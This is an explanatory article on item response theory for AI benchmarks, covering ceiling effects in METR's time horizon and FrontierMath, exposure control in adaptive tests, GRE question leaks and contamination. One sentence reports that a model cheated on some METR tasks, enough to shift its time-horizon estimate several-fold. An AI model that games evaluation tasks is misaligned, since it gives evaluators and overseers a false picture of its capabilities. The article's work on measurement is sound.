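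The evidence for one dominant ability is strongest in general capability tests. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates abilities separately on benchmarks that developers use during pre-training and finds that most of the estimates are strongly aligned. Li and colleagues report that ability rankings on GSM8K correlated at 0.74 with those on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, compared with 0.50 for rankings by percentage correct. Between college and high-school chemistry, the correlations were 0.90 for ability rankings and 0.44 for percentage correct. These comparisons use different items, so they are better evidence of a shared ability than agreement within one benchmark.

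Scores on different tasks can be strongly correlated among past models even if the tasks require different skills, because bigger models with more training improve at nearly everything. A developer who trains a model heavily on mathematics can raise its mathematics scores without raising its other scores as much. The model's θ then depends on how many mathematics items the test selects, whereas for earlier models θ rose with all the skills.

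A single scale already fits existing models poorly on safety benchmarks. The one-factor model that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted to eight benchmarks left more than half of the variance unexplained and had an RMSEA of 0.32, far above the 0.10 that counts as poor. Ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusal. A model can therefore trade ability on one kind of benchmark for ability on the other.

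The study's conclusion that there are three factors is less certain. Two factors explain 69% of the variance, and three explain 77%. One version of a standard test for the number of factors retained three and another retained two, and the study reports no clear choice between them. The grouping of the benchmarks may also partly reflect how they are scored, a possibility the study doesn't discuss. All four benchmarks in the "refusal strictness" group use a language model as the judge, while both in the "contextual harm" group use string matching, which looks for set phrases in the reply. The two "truthfulness" benchmarks use other automated scorers. Scoring method can't explain the negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, however, because it uses the same kind of judge as HarmBench.

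Factors can also come from quirks that no tester intended to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* analyses simple puzzles from the bAbI benchmark, in which sheep are afraid of mice, Jessica is a sheep, and the model must work out what Jessica fears. The items fell into three clusters according to their correct answers. One cluster held all 240 items whose answer was "sheep", and another held 326 of the 332 whose answer was "wolf". Models seem to have differed in how readily they name a wolf as something to fear, which partly explains why "wolf" items look easy or hard. The calibrated difficulties would be systematically wrong for a new model without this habit, even if its deductive ability were ordinary.

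The same analysis of MMLU-Pro is more encouraging. The four main factors it found span subjects such as physics and psychology and look like kinds of reasoning, which the benchmark's designers set out to test. GPT-5 proposed labels for these factors and people then revised them, so the labels are suggestions about what the factors mean.

When a bank measures several abilities, testers can fit a statistical model with several values of θ or report a separate score for each ability. Both require more data, and tinyBenchmarks illustrates the risk of estimating many abilities from too few AI models. Testers may still need one of these approaches for a safety bank, since a single score is hard to interpret even for the models whose responses produced it.

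### Evidence that would settle the question

To test convincingly whether item parameters hold for new systems, testers would freeze the parameters on a given date and then give the whole item bank to systems released later. For each system, they would group items by the predicted chance of success and check whether it passed about 70% of those where the prediction was 70%. They would repeat the check within each topic and item format. Accurate predictions across several developers and a full generation of models would be strong evidence that the parameters are properties of the items. If the predictions erred in the same direction on whole groups of items, old and new systems could not be compared on that scale without recalibrating it.

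Most evaluators have too few models to check items one at a time. Detecting a shift of 0.5 logits in a single item's difficulty, with 80% power at the 5% level, takes about 300 old models and 300 new ones, by the same arithmetic as the table of calibration samples. It is more realistic to test groups of items for a shared shift, which is also the kind that biases the estimate most. With 30 new systems that each answer 45 matched items on one topic and 45 on others, testers could detect a shared shift of about 0.2 logits, if it is the same in every system.

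Comparing items within the bank cannot detect a shift that affects every item equally. Detecting one requires a measure from outside the bank, such as success on real tasks that evaluators scored independently. Training compute could also serve. Stanford AIMS Lab cites work by Truong and colleagues (2025) in which estimated ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A new model far from that line would be a reason to examine the item parameters, although better training methods would also lift it above the line.

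Researchers also need to know how much of the variation in scores comes from ability and how much from the choice of items or conditions. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) apply generalizability theory, which divides variation among its sources, to more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The same method could treat developer and release date as sources of variation. Until someone does this for a given item bank, applying its published standard error to a new system means assuming that the system behaves like the old ones.

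## What happens when the bank runs out of hard enough items

Accurate item parameters help little if every item is far too easy for the system taking the test. The bank may never have held hard enough items, or earlier tests may have used them up. Testers can replace used items with new ones of the same kind. Extending the bank's range of difficulty is harder, because it takes questions more difficult than any in the bank, and no earlier system's answers show how difficult they are.

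### When no item is hard enough

Under the Rasch model, a standard error of 0.3 takes about 45 items if their difficulty matches the system's ability, but 246 if they are three logits easier. The table shows the effect on a 50-item test if the hardest items in the bank have difficulty b = 2 and there are plenty of them.

| True ability | Expected right answers out of 50 | Standard error after 50 items | Chance of a perfect score |
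|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 0.28 | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 36.6 | 0.32 | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 44.0 | 0.44 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 47.6 | 0.67 | 9% |
| 6 | 49.1 | 1.06 | 40% |
| 8 | 49.9 | 2.85 | 88% |

If the test has a target standard error of 0.3 and a limit of 50 items, a system with ability 2 reaches the target at item 45. A system with ability 4 would need 106 items, so its test stops at the limit with a standard error of 0.44. Raising the limit soon becomes impractical, since a system with ability 6 would need about 630 items of this difficulty. If evaluators report only the ability estimate, readers cannot tell whether the test reached its target or stopped at the limit.

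A loss of ability is as hard to detect at the ceiling as a gain. If an update cut a system's ability from 8 to 5, its expected score would fall only from 49.9 to 47.6, a drop that two or three faulty items could also produce.

A perfect score has no finite maximum likelihood estimate, so the result depends on a prior. After n right answers, with a standard normal prior, the posterior peaks where

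θ = n(1 − P(θ))

For ten right answers on items with b = 2, the ability estimate is about 2.9. A system with a true ability of 4 passes all ten 28% of the time, and a system with a true ability of 8 does so 98% of the time. Either system gets this same estimate when it passes all ten. The posterior standard deviation is about 0.57, so the usual 95% interval is roughly 1.8 to 4.0, even though the stronger system's true ability is about five logits above the estimate.

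The estimate depends on how long the perfect run lasted:

| Right answers in a row at b = 2 | Ability estimate | Standard deviation of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.90 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 4.35 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 6.96 | 0.36 |

A stronger system can therefore get a lower estimate than a weaker one. A system with ability 6 has a 16% chance of passing 100 of these items in a row, which would give it an estimate of 4.95, while a system with ability 8 that stopped after ten right answers would get 2.9. The choice of prior can have as large an effect. Widening its standard deviation from 1 to 3 raises the estimate for the same ten right answers from 2.9 to 4.9. If one of the ten items has a wrong answer key, a system that answers all ten correctly is marked wrong on that item and gets 2.6.

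### When testing uses up the hard items

Examination boards watch for this problem because test takers share questions they remember. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (von Davier, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo monitors the item bank for its English test. The main measure is the effective bank size, the number of items in the bank divided by the number used per session. This is how many complete tests the bank can supply before any item repeats, and the paper recommends at least 20 for high-stakes tests.

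That figure holds only if the software uses all items equally often, and an adaptive test uses some more than others. Von Davier and colleagues therefore multiply it by exp(H)/n, where n is the number of items and H is the entropy of their shares of use. The factor is 1 if every item gets equal use and falls toward 1/n as use concentrates on a single item. In their example, a bank with an effective size of 40 and a factor of 0.25 can supply only about 10 distinct tests.

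Even the corrected figure can meet the guideline when the bank is short of items at one level of ability. For example, a bank of 1,000 items whose difficulties follow a standard normal distribution has an effective bank size of 20 for a 50-item test, which meets the guideline. About 683 of those items lie within one logit of a system with ability 0, enough for 13 tests without repetition. Only 67 lie that close to a system with ability 2.5, enough for one test, and only six to a system with ability 3.5. If the software drew each test at ability 2.5 from those 67 items, each item would appear in about 75% of the tests at that level. For this reason, Duolingo's metrics include the highest exposure rate within any band of ability. Von Davier and colleagues give 20% as a common ceiling for an item's exposure across all test-takers.

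AI evaluators are especially likely to run short of hard items because they most want to test the newest and strongest systems, which all need the same few items at the top of the bank's difficulty range. Reusing those items is safe only if no later system has learned the answers. Evaluators can instead spread use more evenly by choosing less informative items, but this makes each test longer or less precise.

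### METR's time horizon

The best-documented case of a test running out of hard items is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it, a system's 50% time horizon is the time people typically take on tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the fitting. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

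log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, and the horizon is the t at which the log-odds are zero. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this is an application of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty and the horizon in place of ability. METR gives every system the same tasks, so the test isn't adaptive, but a ceiling affects it in the same way as an adaptive test.

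In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The added long tasks narrowed the uncertainty for strong systems. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR noted that the suite still had relatively few tasks that the latest systems failed.

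Four months later, the suite had reached its limit. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Five tasks are too few for a precise estimate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of about 0.6 on METR's original suite, so each doubling of the time a task takes humans lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6. Five tasks exactly at a system's level contribute 1.25 units of information, which gives a standard error of 0.89 logits. That is about one and a half doublings, or nearly a factor of three in human time. Shorter tasks add some information, but less as the system improves.

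In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of the next model it tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. The scoring of these runs mattered so much partly because of the suite's ceiling. Near a perfect score, the estimate depends on the few remaining failures, so a decision about how to score a handful of runs can change it several-fold. Suppose that a suite consists of 31 tasks of 16 hours each and β is 0.6. A system that passes 15 tasks has a horizon of 14.9 hours, and one more pass raises it to 17.2. A system that passes 29 has a horizon of about 350 hours, and one more pass raises it to about 810.

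Repeating the same tasks doesn't help much. METR runs each task six times, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, running one task six times gives about as much information about its overall success rate as running 1.4 different tasks once each.

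### FrontierMath Tier 4

Mathematics benchmarks have also run out of hard enough problems. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a small set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. It then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

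Even a system that solves all 43 problems in a single attempt could, at 95% confidence, have a true success rate as low as 93% on problems like these. A perfect score also puts no upper limit on the system's ability. The set can still rank weaker or cheaper systems, and it could reveal a large loss of ability in a strong one. But two systems that solve nearly every problem could differ widely in ability, and any gap between their scores may come from errors in the problems. Epoch's corrected edition dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A system loses a point when it correctly solves a problem whose answer key is wrong.

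### Linking harder items to the old scale

Testers can write harder items, but they must put the new difficulties on the same scale as the old ones for new ability estimates to be comparable with earlier results. One way is to keep some old items in the new test as anchors, calibrate the combined set, and shift the new scale by the difference between the anchors' old and new average difficulty. The two-parameter model also requires stretching or shrinking the scale. Testers can instead give both sets of items to the same AI models and match the average and spread of the models' abilities, as Li and colleagues did when they calibrated one bank in parts.

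Either method needs models that pass some items and fail others in both sets. Anchors that the newest systems always pass are of little use, as are old models that fail every new item. Locating a set of new items relative to the anchors with a standard error of 0.1 logits takes at least 400 answers on anchors at the models' own level, or about 2,200 if the anchors are three logits below it. Errors also build up over repeated revisions. If ten successive links have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.1 logits, the combined standard error is 0.32 logits.

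METR's change of task suite shows how much a scale can change even when most of the tasks are kept. Both suites express ability in human time, so METR didn't need to convert one scale to the other, and the two should give the same horizons apart from chance. The new suite kept 155 of the old tasks, 102 of them unchanged. But METR found that GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 16 times that GPT-4 version's on the old suite and 59 times on the new one.

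METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and random noise, and thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131.

Correcting for this with a link based on a few models would be risky. A straight line through those two models' results on the logarithmic scale predicts that Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 289 minutes on the old suite, would score about 630 on the new one. It scored 320, with an interval from 170 to 729. The interval includes the prediction, but a link too imprecise to distinguish 320 minutes from 630 is also too imprecise to extend the scale to even stronger systems.

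Some analysts extend the scale without new tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Among models with both measures, a gain of about five index points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Benjamin Todd, founder of the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

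This is a link through common models, but it assumes the relationship continues beyond the observed range. METR found that extrapolating a horizon from a benchmark's overall score alone can give large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length.

Naam objects that results from inside AI companies differ greatly from these estimates. On real work, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, where he adjusted the figure upward to account for unclear or unsolvable tasks. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from the index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. This is strong evidence against reading a time horizon as a forecast of what a system can do at work. It is weaker evidence against the link itself, because the tasks also differ in kind. METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR times people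 who are new to them. Naam cites an estimate that an expert already familiar with the work could be up to ten times faster.

METR has since built harder tasks. It published the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

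Models fail some of those tasks, which makes it possible to measure their ability again. But if the tasks require judgment that the coding tasks didn't, they may measure a second ability, and then no linear rescaling will put both sets on one scale. Newsroom America reports that the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. This is what one would expect if there were two abilities, but the judgment tasks may simply be harder.

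### Calibrating items that few systems can solve

Maximum likelihood gives no finite difficulty estimate (b) for an item that every calibration model fails, just as it gives no finite ability estimate for a model with a perfect score. The harder the item is assumed to be, the more probable the failures become. If 50 models of ability 0 try an item with a true difficulty of 4, each has a 1.8% chance of passing, and there is a 40% chance that none will. If one passes, the estimated difficulty is 3.9, and if two pass, it is 3.2, so a single lucky or leaked answer can move the estimate by 0.7 logits. A standard error of 0.3 would take about 630 such models, more than most AI evaluators have.

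Every model may also fail an item because the answer key is wrong, and an expert may need days to check the answer to a problem at the frontier.

Human time offers a way around the shortage of successes, which is one of the main attractions of METR's method. Testers can measure how long a task takes people even if no AI system has passed it. But measured human times are also scarce for the longest tasks. METR had them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that valid measurements were missing for 29% of tasks across the whole suite.

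In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much errors in the human task times affect METR's results. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the estimated pace of progress is more reliable than any one system's horizon. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could also change the doubling time.

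The other assumption is that human time tracks difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 systems by replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI systems barely rose between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30, but outside that range it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Raising a system's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's line.

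Above 30 minutes, task difficulty rises almost in a straight line with human completion time, which gives some support for using human time to estimate the difficulty of longer tasks. That support is weakest where the suite has the fewest tasks, and another flat region beyond 16 hours would have gone unnoticed. If there is one, a system could double its time horizon several times with little gain in ability.

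### Items generated to match the system

A bank can't run out if software writes new items during the test. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Bar*, propose a method of this kind called GETA. It first uses an existing dataset to train two components, one that estimates abilities and item parameters from answers, and a language model that writes items to a requested difficulty. The rest is a loop:

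1. The software requests several items whose difficulty equals the system's current estimate.
2. Every system under test answers the new items, and the software estimates the items' actual difficulty from those answers.
3. Items close to the requested difficulty count toward the score. Items far from it become training data for the generator, so that it can learn to write items outside the original range.

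GETA measures how well a model's responses conform to human values, in areas such as social bias and toxicity, not its capability. Jiang, Yi and colleagues report that its results agreed with models' behaviour on unseen items better than those of existing methods did. They argue that a fixed bank overestimates models once its items become too easy. This is true of a percentage taken at face value and of a maximum likelihood estimate, which becomes infinite, but an estimate with a standard normal prior is too low, like the 2.9 for a system with ability 8.

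The generator doesn't remove the calibration problem, because an item's difficulty is still estimated from the answers of the systems under test. If ten systems take the test and one is far ahead, an item that only the leader passes could be slightly or vastly too hard for the other nine. The loop also can't find the leader's limit until the generator writes an item the leader fails. If all ten systems improved together, new items would look easier than they are on the old scale, and the estimates would understate the improvement. Old items with fixed difficulties could prevent this, but only if the systems still failed some of them.

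Capability test items also need correct answers, unlike prompts that tempt a model into a toxic reply. A generator weaker than the system under test may be unable to supply the solution to a mathematics problem. Von Davier and colleagues describe Duolingo's more cautious process. Experts specify the items, software generates them, and people review them for quality and then for fairness. Duolingo then pilots the items to measure their difficulty and discrimination before using them in the test. Piloting works because a language test has a steady supply of people at every level. For an item at the frontier of AI, only a few systems may be strong enough to make a pilot informative.

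Generated items are most promising where software can compute the answer and control what makes the task hard, such as the number of steps in a calculation. If testers varied the number of steps, as Voudouris and colleagues propose, they could use the results to place longer problems on the scale before any system has solved them. This would be extrapolation, as METR does with human time. But a generator can produce hundreds of problems at each length, so testers could check the prediction as soon as a new system began to solve the longer ones.

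## What happens when systems have seen the items

An item measures ability only while test-takers can't learn its answer in advance. A paper examination can use fresh questions each time because everyone takes it within the same few days. An adaptive test usually draws on the same item bank all year, so early test-takers can pass items on to later ones.

### Memorised questions on the GRE

Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced an adaptive version of the GRE in November 1993 and drew on a single pool of questions until October 1994, when it switched to a second pool. In the second half of 1994, Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent 22 employees to take the test. Between late October and early December, 18 Kaplan employees took it and reported the questions they remembered, from which Kaplan compiled a list of about 200. ETS later sued, and the judge's opinion, *Educ. Testing Serv.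 v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (Motz, 1997), recounts the episode.

Kaplan estimated that the questions its employees remembered made up 70% to 80% of those on the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). That would mean the pool held between 250 and 290 questions. If each employee had remembered a random selection, about 20 questions apiece would have been enough to cover that share.

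Kaplan's figure warrants some caution. Motz wrote that the company arguably overstated the security problem and misled the press about how much organisation the exercise had taken. ETS said at the time that it had no evidence of compromised results. But according to *ETS and Test Cheating* by FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing, ETS's president later conceded in a deposition that one or two good memorisers could have given a later test-taker a substantial advantage. ETS suspended the test for a week, then offered it less often and began to rotate its question pools. Viadero (1998) reported that Kaplan settled the lawsuit in January 1998 by paying $150,000 and agreeing not to memorise ETS questions again.

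The Kaplan episode showed that test-takers could reconstruct a pool. Stronger evidence that leaks changed scores came in 2002, when ETS found websites in China and Korea that posted questions and answers from the live computer-based GRE. In a press release reprinted in CERNET's *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002), ETS announced that it would return to paper tests in China, Taiwan and Korea from October and use each test only once.

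Average verbal scores had risen by 100 points in China and 50 in Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800, according to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002). ETS did not know how many of the roughly 55,000 test-takers a year in the affected places had used the websites. If half of those in China had used them, and nobody else's scores there had changed, the users' scores would have risen by 200 points on average.

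A rise in scores could also come from better teaching or a change in who takes the test, but ETS had two reasons to blame the websites. The chair of the GRE board told CBS News in *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters* that ETS had compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only where the websites were in use. Graduate schools also complained that some applicants with high verbal scores knew little English. Together these facts make a strong case, though neither would be conclusive alone, and both came from outside the test-takers' answers.

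### Why the best items wear out first

The usual selection rule picks the most informative item. Information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so the rule can pick a highly discriminating item even when its difficulty is far from the system's ability. An item with discrimination a = 1.5 gives more information than a perfectly matched item with a = 1 for any system whose ability is within 1.28 logits of the first item's difficulty. If abilities follow a standard normal distribution and the first item has medium difficulty, this includes 80% of systems.

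The start of the test adds to the problem because every system begins with the same estimate. Without some randomness, each system gets the same first item, then one of only two possible second items, depending on whether it answered the first correctly.

The same rule leaves other items underused. *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration* simulated tests drawn from 180 items. When selection was random, exposure varied across items by about 4% of the average. When selection was fully adaptive and each item measured one ability, exposure varied by 40% to 44%, and 12% to 16% of the items were underexposed.

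Heavy use destroys the discrimination that led the software to select an item. Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, point out that an item becomes easier once test-takers have prepared for it, which raises their ability estimates. The software keeps selecting the item because it still uses the discrimination measured at calibration.

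### Controlling how often an item appears

The simplest control is to choose at random among the few best items. In 1983, McBride and Martin proposed drawing the first item from the best five, the second from the best four, and so on, so that from the fifth item on the software always takes the best. Kingsbury and Zara's "randomesque" method of 1989 draws from a group of the same size throughout the test. ATLAS, the adaptive test of Li and colleagues, uses this method with a group of five.

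Choosing at random among the best items reduces precision only slightly if those items are nearly equal. Suppose five matched items have discriminations of 1.3, 1.35, 1.4, 1.45 and 1.5. Drawing one at random gives 13% less information on average than taking the best, which makes the standard error about 7% larger.

Drawing at random from the five best items at each step also gives limited protection, because an item that isn't drawn stays available. An item that remains among the best five has a 67% chance of being drawn within five steps and an 89% chance within ten. *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* notes that the method may not hold the highest exposure rate to a target, though it stops test-takers of similar ability from all getting the same item.

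Sympson and Hetter's method of 1985 sets such a target directly. It separates the chance that the software selects an item, P(S), from the chance that it then shows the item, P(A|S). The overall exposure rate is the product:

P(A) = P(A|S) × P(S)

If the software would select an item in 60% of tests and the target is 20%, it should show the item one time in three. The procedure has two stages:

1. Before the test goes live, testers simulate many test-takers, count how often the software selects each item, and lower P(A|S) for those above the target. Blocking one item makes others more popular, so they repeat the simulation until all the rates settle.
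2. During a live test, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 for the selected item. If the number is no higher than P(A|S), the software shows the item. Otherwise it blocks the item for the rest of that test and considers the next best.

The rates hold only if real test-takers resemble the simulated ones. Suppose the software selects a hard item only for systems with abilities between 2 and 3. Such systems make up 2% of a standard normal population, so the item needs no restriction. If evaluators then test only frontier systems, and all of them fall in that range, the item appears every time. Later versions of the method set separate limits for each level of ability. *Conducting simulation studies for computerized adaptive testing using SimulCAT* describes this as common practice in high-stakes tests.

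Any limit on exposure reduces precision, because the software has to use items other than the best ones. The table illustrates this for a 50-item test drawn evenly from the most discriminating part of a 1,000-item bank. In this hypothetical example, every item's difficulty matches the system's ability, and discriminations are normally distributed with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

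| Items in use | Exposure rate of each | Standard error | Share of the next test already shown after 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50 | 100% | 0.165 | 100% |
| Best 250 | 20% | 0.186 | 89% |
| Best 500 | 10% | 0.201 | 65% |
| All 1,000 | 5% | 0.231 | 40% |

Using the whole bank makes the standard error 40% larger than using only the best 50 items. Recovering the lost precision would take about 98 items, which would nearly double the exposure rate again. In practice the loss should be smaller than the table shows, because some of the items with the highest estimated discriminations rank that high by chance.

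### Saving the sharpest items for later

Chang and Ying proposed a different approach in 1999, arguing that highly discriminating items are wasted while the ability estimate is still poor. Their a-stratified method sorts the item bank into layers by discrimination. The test starts in the layer with the lowest discrimination and moves up a layer at each stage. Within a layer, the software picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate and ignores discrimination.

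The method works poorly when harder items also tend to discriminate better, as they often do. The low layers then contain mostly easy items, so strong test-takers all get the few hard ones. Chang, Qian and Ying fixed this in 2001 by sorting the items into small blocks of similar difficulty and dividing each block among the layers.

Barrada, Mazuela and Olea, in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, tested both versions in simulations. They generated 20 banks of 250 items, and 5,000 simulated people took a 30-item test from each bank. When item difficulty and discrimination correlated at 0.5, blocking cut their measure of uneven item use from 18.0 to 4.7. This corresponds to a drop in average overlap between two tests from about 19% to 14%. Perfectly even use would give 12%. The typical error in the ability estimates also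 fell slightly, from 0.302 to 0.291.

They then replaced discrimination with the most information an item can give, which also accounts for guessing, and this reduced the error by a further 4%. More even use therefore didn't reduce accuracy in these comparisons. But all the versions were stratified, so the study doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by stratifying instead of always choosing the most informative item. Stratification also doesn't limit how often any single item is used. Georgiadou and colleagues report that Parshall and colleagues found extreme overuse of some items and responded by "freezing" an item until its exposure rate fell below a limit.

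### Thompson sampling and the Duolingo English Test

*S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026) combines exposure control with calibration, and was developed for the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam. Testers normally pilot new items to estimate their parameters, but a pilot is slow and shows people the items before they count toward scores. S2A3 puts new items straight into the live test, starting from a range of plausible parameters that a statistical model predicts from features such as how common a word is.

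For each item in the test, the software takes these steps:

1. It draws one plausible pair of a and b for every available item, a technique called Thompson sampling. An item with uncertain parameters sometimes gets a high draw, so it has a chance of being used and becoming better known.
2. It calculates how much information each item would give under the drawn values, averaged over the test-taker's likely abilities. Call this r.
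3. It picks an item at random with probability proportional to w × r^β. The weight w is a Sympson-Hetter limit for that item, and β sets how strongly the software favours informative items. When β is 0, information has no influence, and when β is very large, the most informative item nearly always wins.
4. It marks the answer and updates the ability estimate, averaging over all plausible values of a and b. Sharpnack and colleagues call this "soft scoring". It flattens the probability curve of a poorly known item, so the answer moves the estimate less.

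If two items have equal w and their information is 0.50 and 0.25, the software picks the more informative one twice as often as the other when β = 1 and 16 times as often when β = 4.

The study simulated 100,000 test sessions with 27 vocabulary items each. The target was a maximum exposure rate of 1% overall and 10% at any level of ability. The overall maximum slightly exceeded the target, at 1.09% to 1.24%, while the maximum at any level of ability stayed below 6%.

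Thompson sampling barely reduced accuracy. The typical error on the two types of vocabulary item was 0.468 and 0.432, compared with 0.468 and 0.430 when the software used the average parameters instead of drawing them at random. Both versions had the same exposure limits, so the comparison measures the effect of exploring uncertain items but not the effect of limiting exposure. The simulation also drew its "true" parameters from the same distributions the software used, which assumes that those distributions correctly describe the uncertainty about new items.

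A language test can refine its new items quickly because it has a steady stream of test-takers. Conventional calibration takes hundreds of answers per item, and few AI evaluators have hundreds of systems to test. Soft scoring would still help them, because it limits the influence of poorly calibrated items.

### Monitoring the health of a bank

Exposure limits are useful only if testers check what happens in live use. Von Davier and colleagues describe a monitoring system, AQuAP, that starts from the effective bank size, which is the number of complete tests given before any item repeats. They call a bank constrained if this number is below 10 and moderately healthy if it is between 10 and 50. Above 50, they expect strong protection against memorisation.

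This figure does not show how evenly the software uses the items. The "rarely administered fraction" is the share of items that appear less than 3% as often as they would under even use. If that share is high and a few items have very high exposure rates, a small part of the bank supplies most of the items administered. Duolingo simulates the test after each significant change to the bank and adjusts the selection rule before the change goes live.

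These measures reduce precision, and the S2A3 simulations give an idea of how Duolingo balances the two. The effective bank size, adjusted for uneven use, was about 300 out of a possible 595, roughly what it would be if half the items were used equally and the other half never appeared.

### Why a low exposure rate is weak protection

An exposure rate describes one test, but leaks accumulate over many. If each test shows an item with probability r, independently of other tests, the chance that at least one of n tests has shown it is

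1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

When all items have the same rate, this is also the expected share of the bank that has been shown.

| Exposure rate per test | After 10 tests | After 20 tests | After 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8% | 15% | 55% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 12% | 72% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% |

An effective bank size of 50 corresponds to an average exposure rate of 2%. After 50 tests drawn at random from such a bank, about 64% of the items will have appeared at least once. This can be acceptable in human testing, where each person remembers a few questions and tells a few friends, but it is much less acceptable if showing an item once reveals it to every later test-taker.

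When some items are used more often than others, the share of the bank that remains unseen overstates how much of the next test is secure. Suppose a bank has 1,000 items, and each 50-item test draws half its items from 50 popular ones and half from the remaining 950. After ten tests, only 27% of the bank has been shown, compared with 40% under even use. But 62% of the items in the next test have been shown, again compared with 40%.

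Li and colleagues report that exposure in ATLAS stays below 12% on all five of their benchmarks, and that two models' tests share 11% to 23% of their items. They infer from this that ATLAS uses the item bank broadly. The 12% is probably an average over the bank. It can't be the rate for the most used item, because ATLAS gives every model the same first item, the one with difficulty closest to zero, so that item's exposure is 100%.

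On HellaSwag, tests averaged 41 items from a bank of 5,600. If the software used every item equally often, two tests would share less than 1% of their items on average. An overlap of 11% to 23% would result from drawing evenly on only about 180 to 370 items, so most of the bank does little to protect the test.

Exposure control can protect only items that start out secret. ATLAS draws on public benchmarks, and its developers have released the calibrated item banks, so anyone can train a model on every item before first testing it. The low exposure rates in ATLAS therefore do not keep its items secret, though the same software could run on a private bank.

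### What is different about AI systems

When evaluators test an AI system through its developer's online service, they send every item to the developer's computers. The developer may store these items, and they can end up in training data even if nobody intends to cheat. A contract can forbid this, but evaluators usually can't check whether the developer complies. Evaluators can withhold the answer key, which helps with very hard items, but the developer could work out the answers to most items or pay someone to do so.

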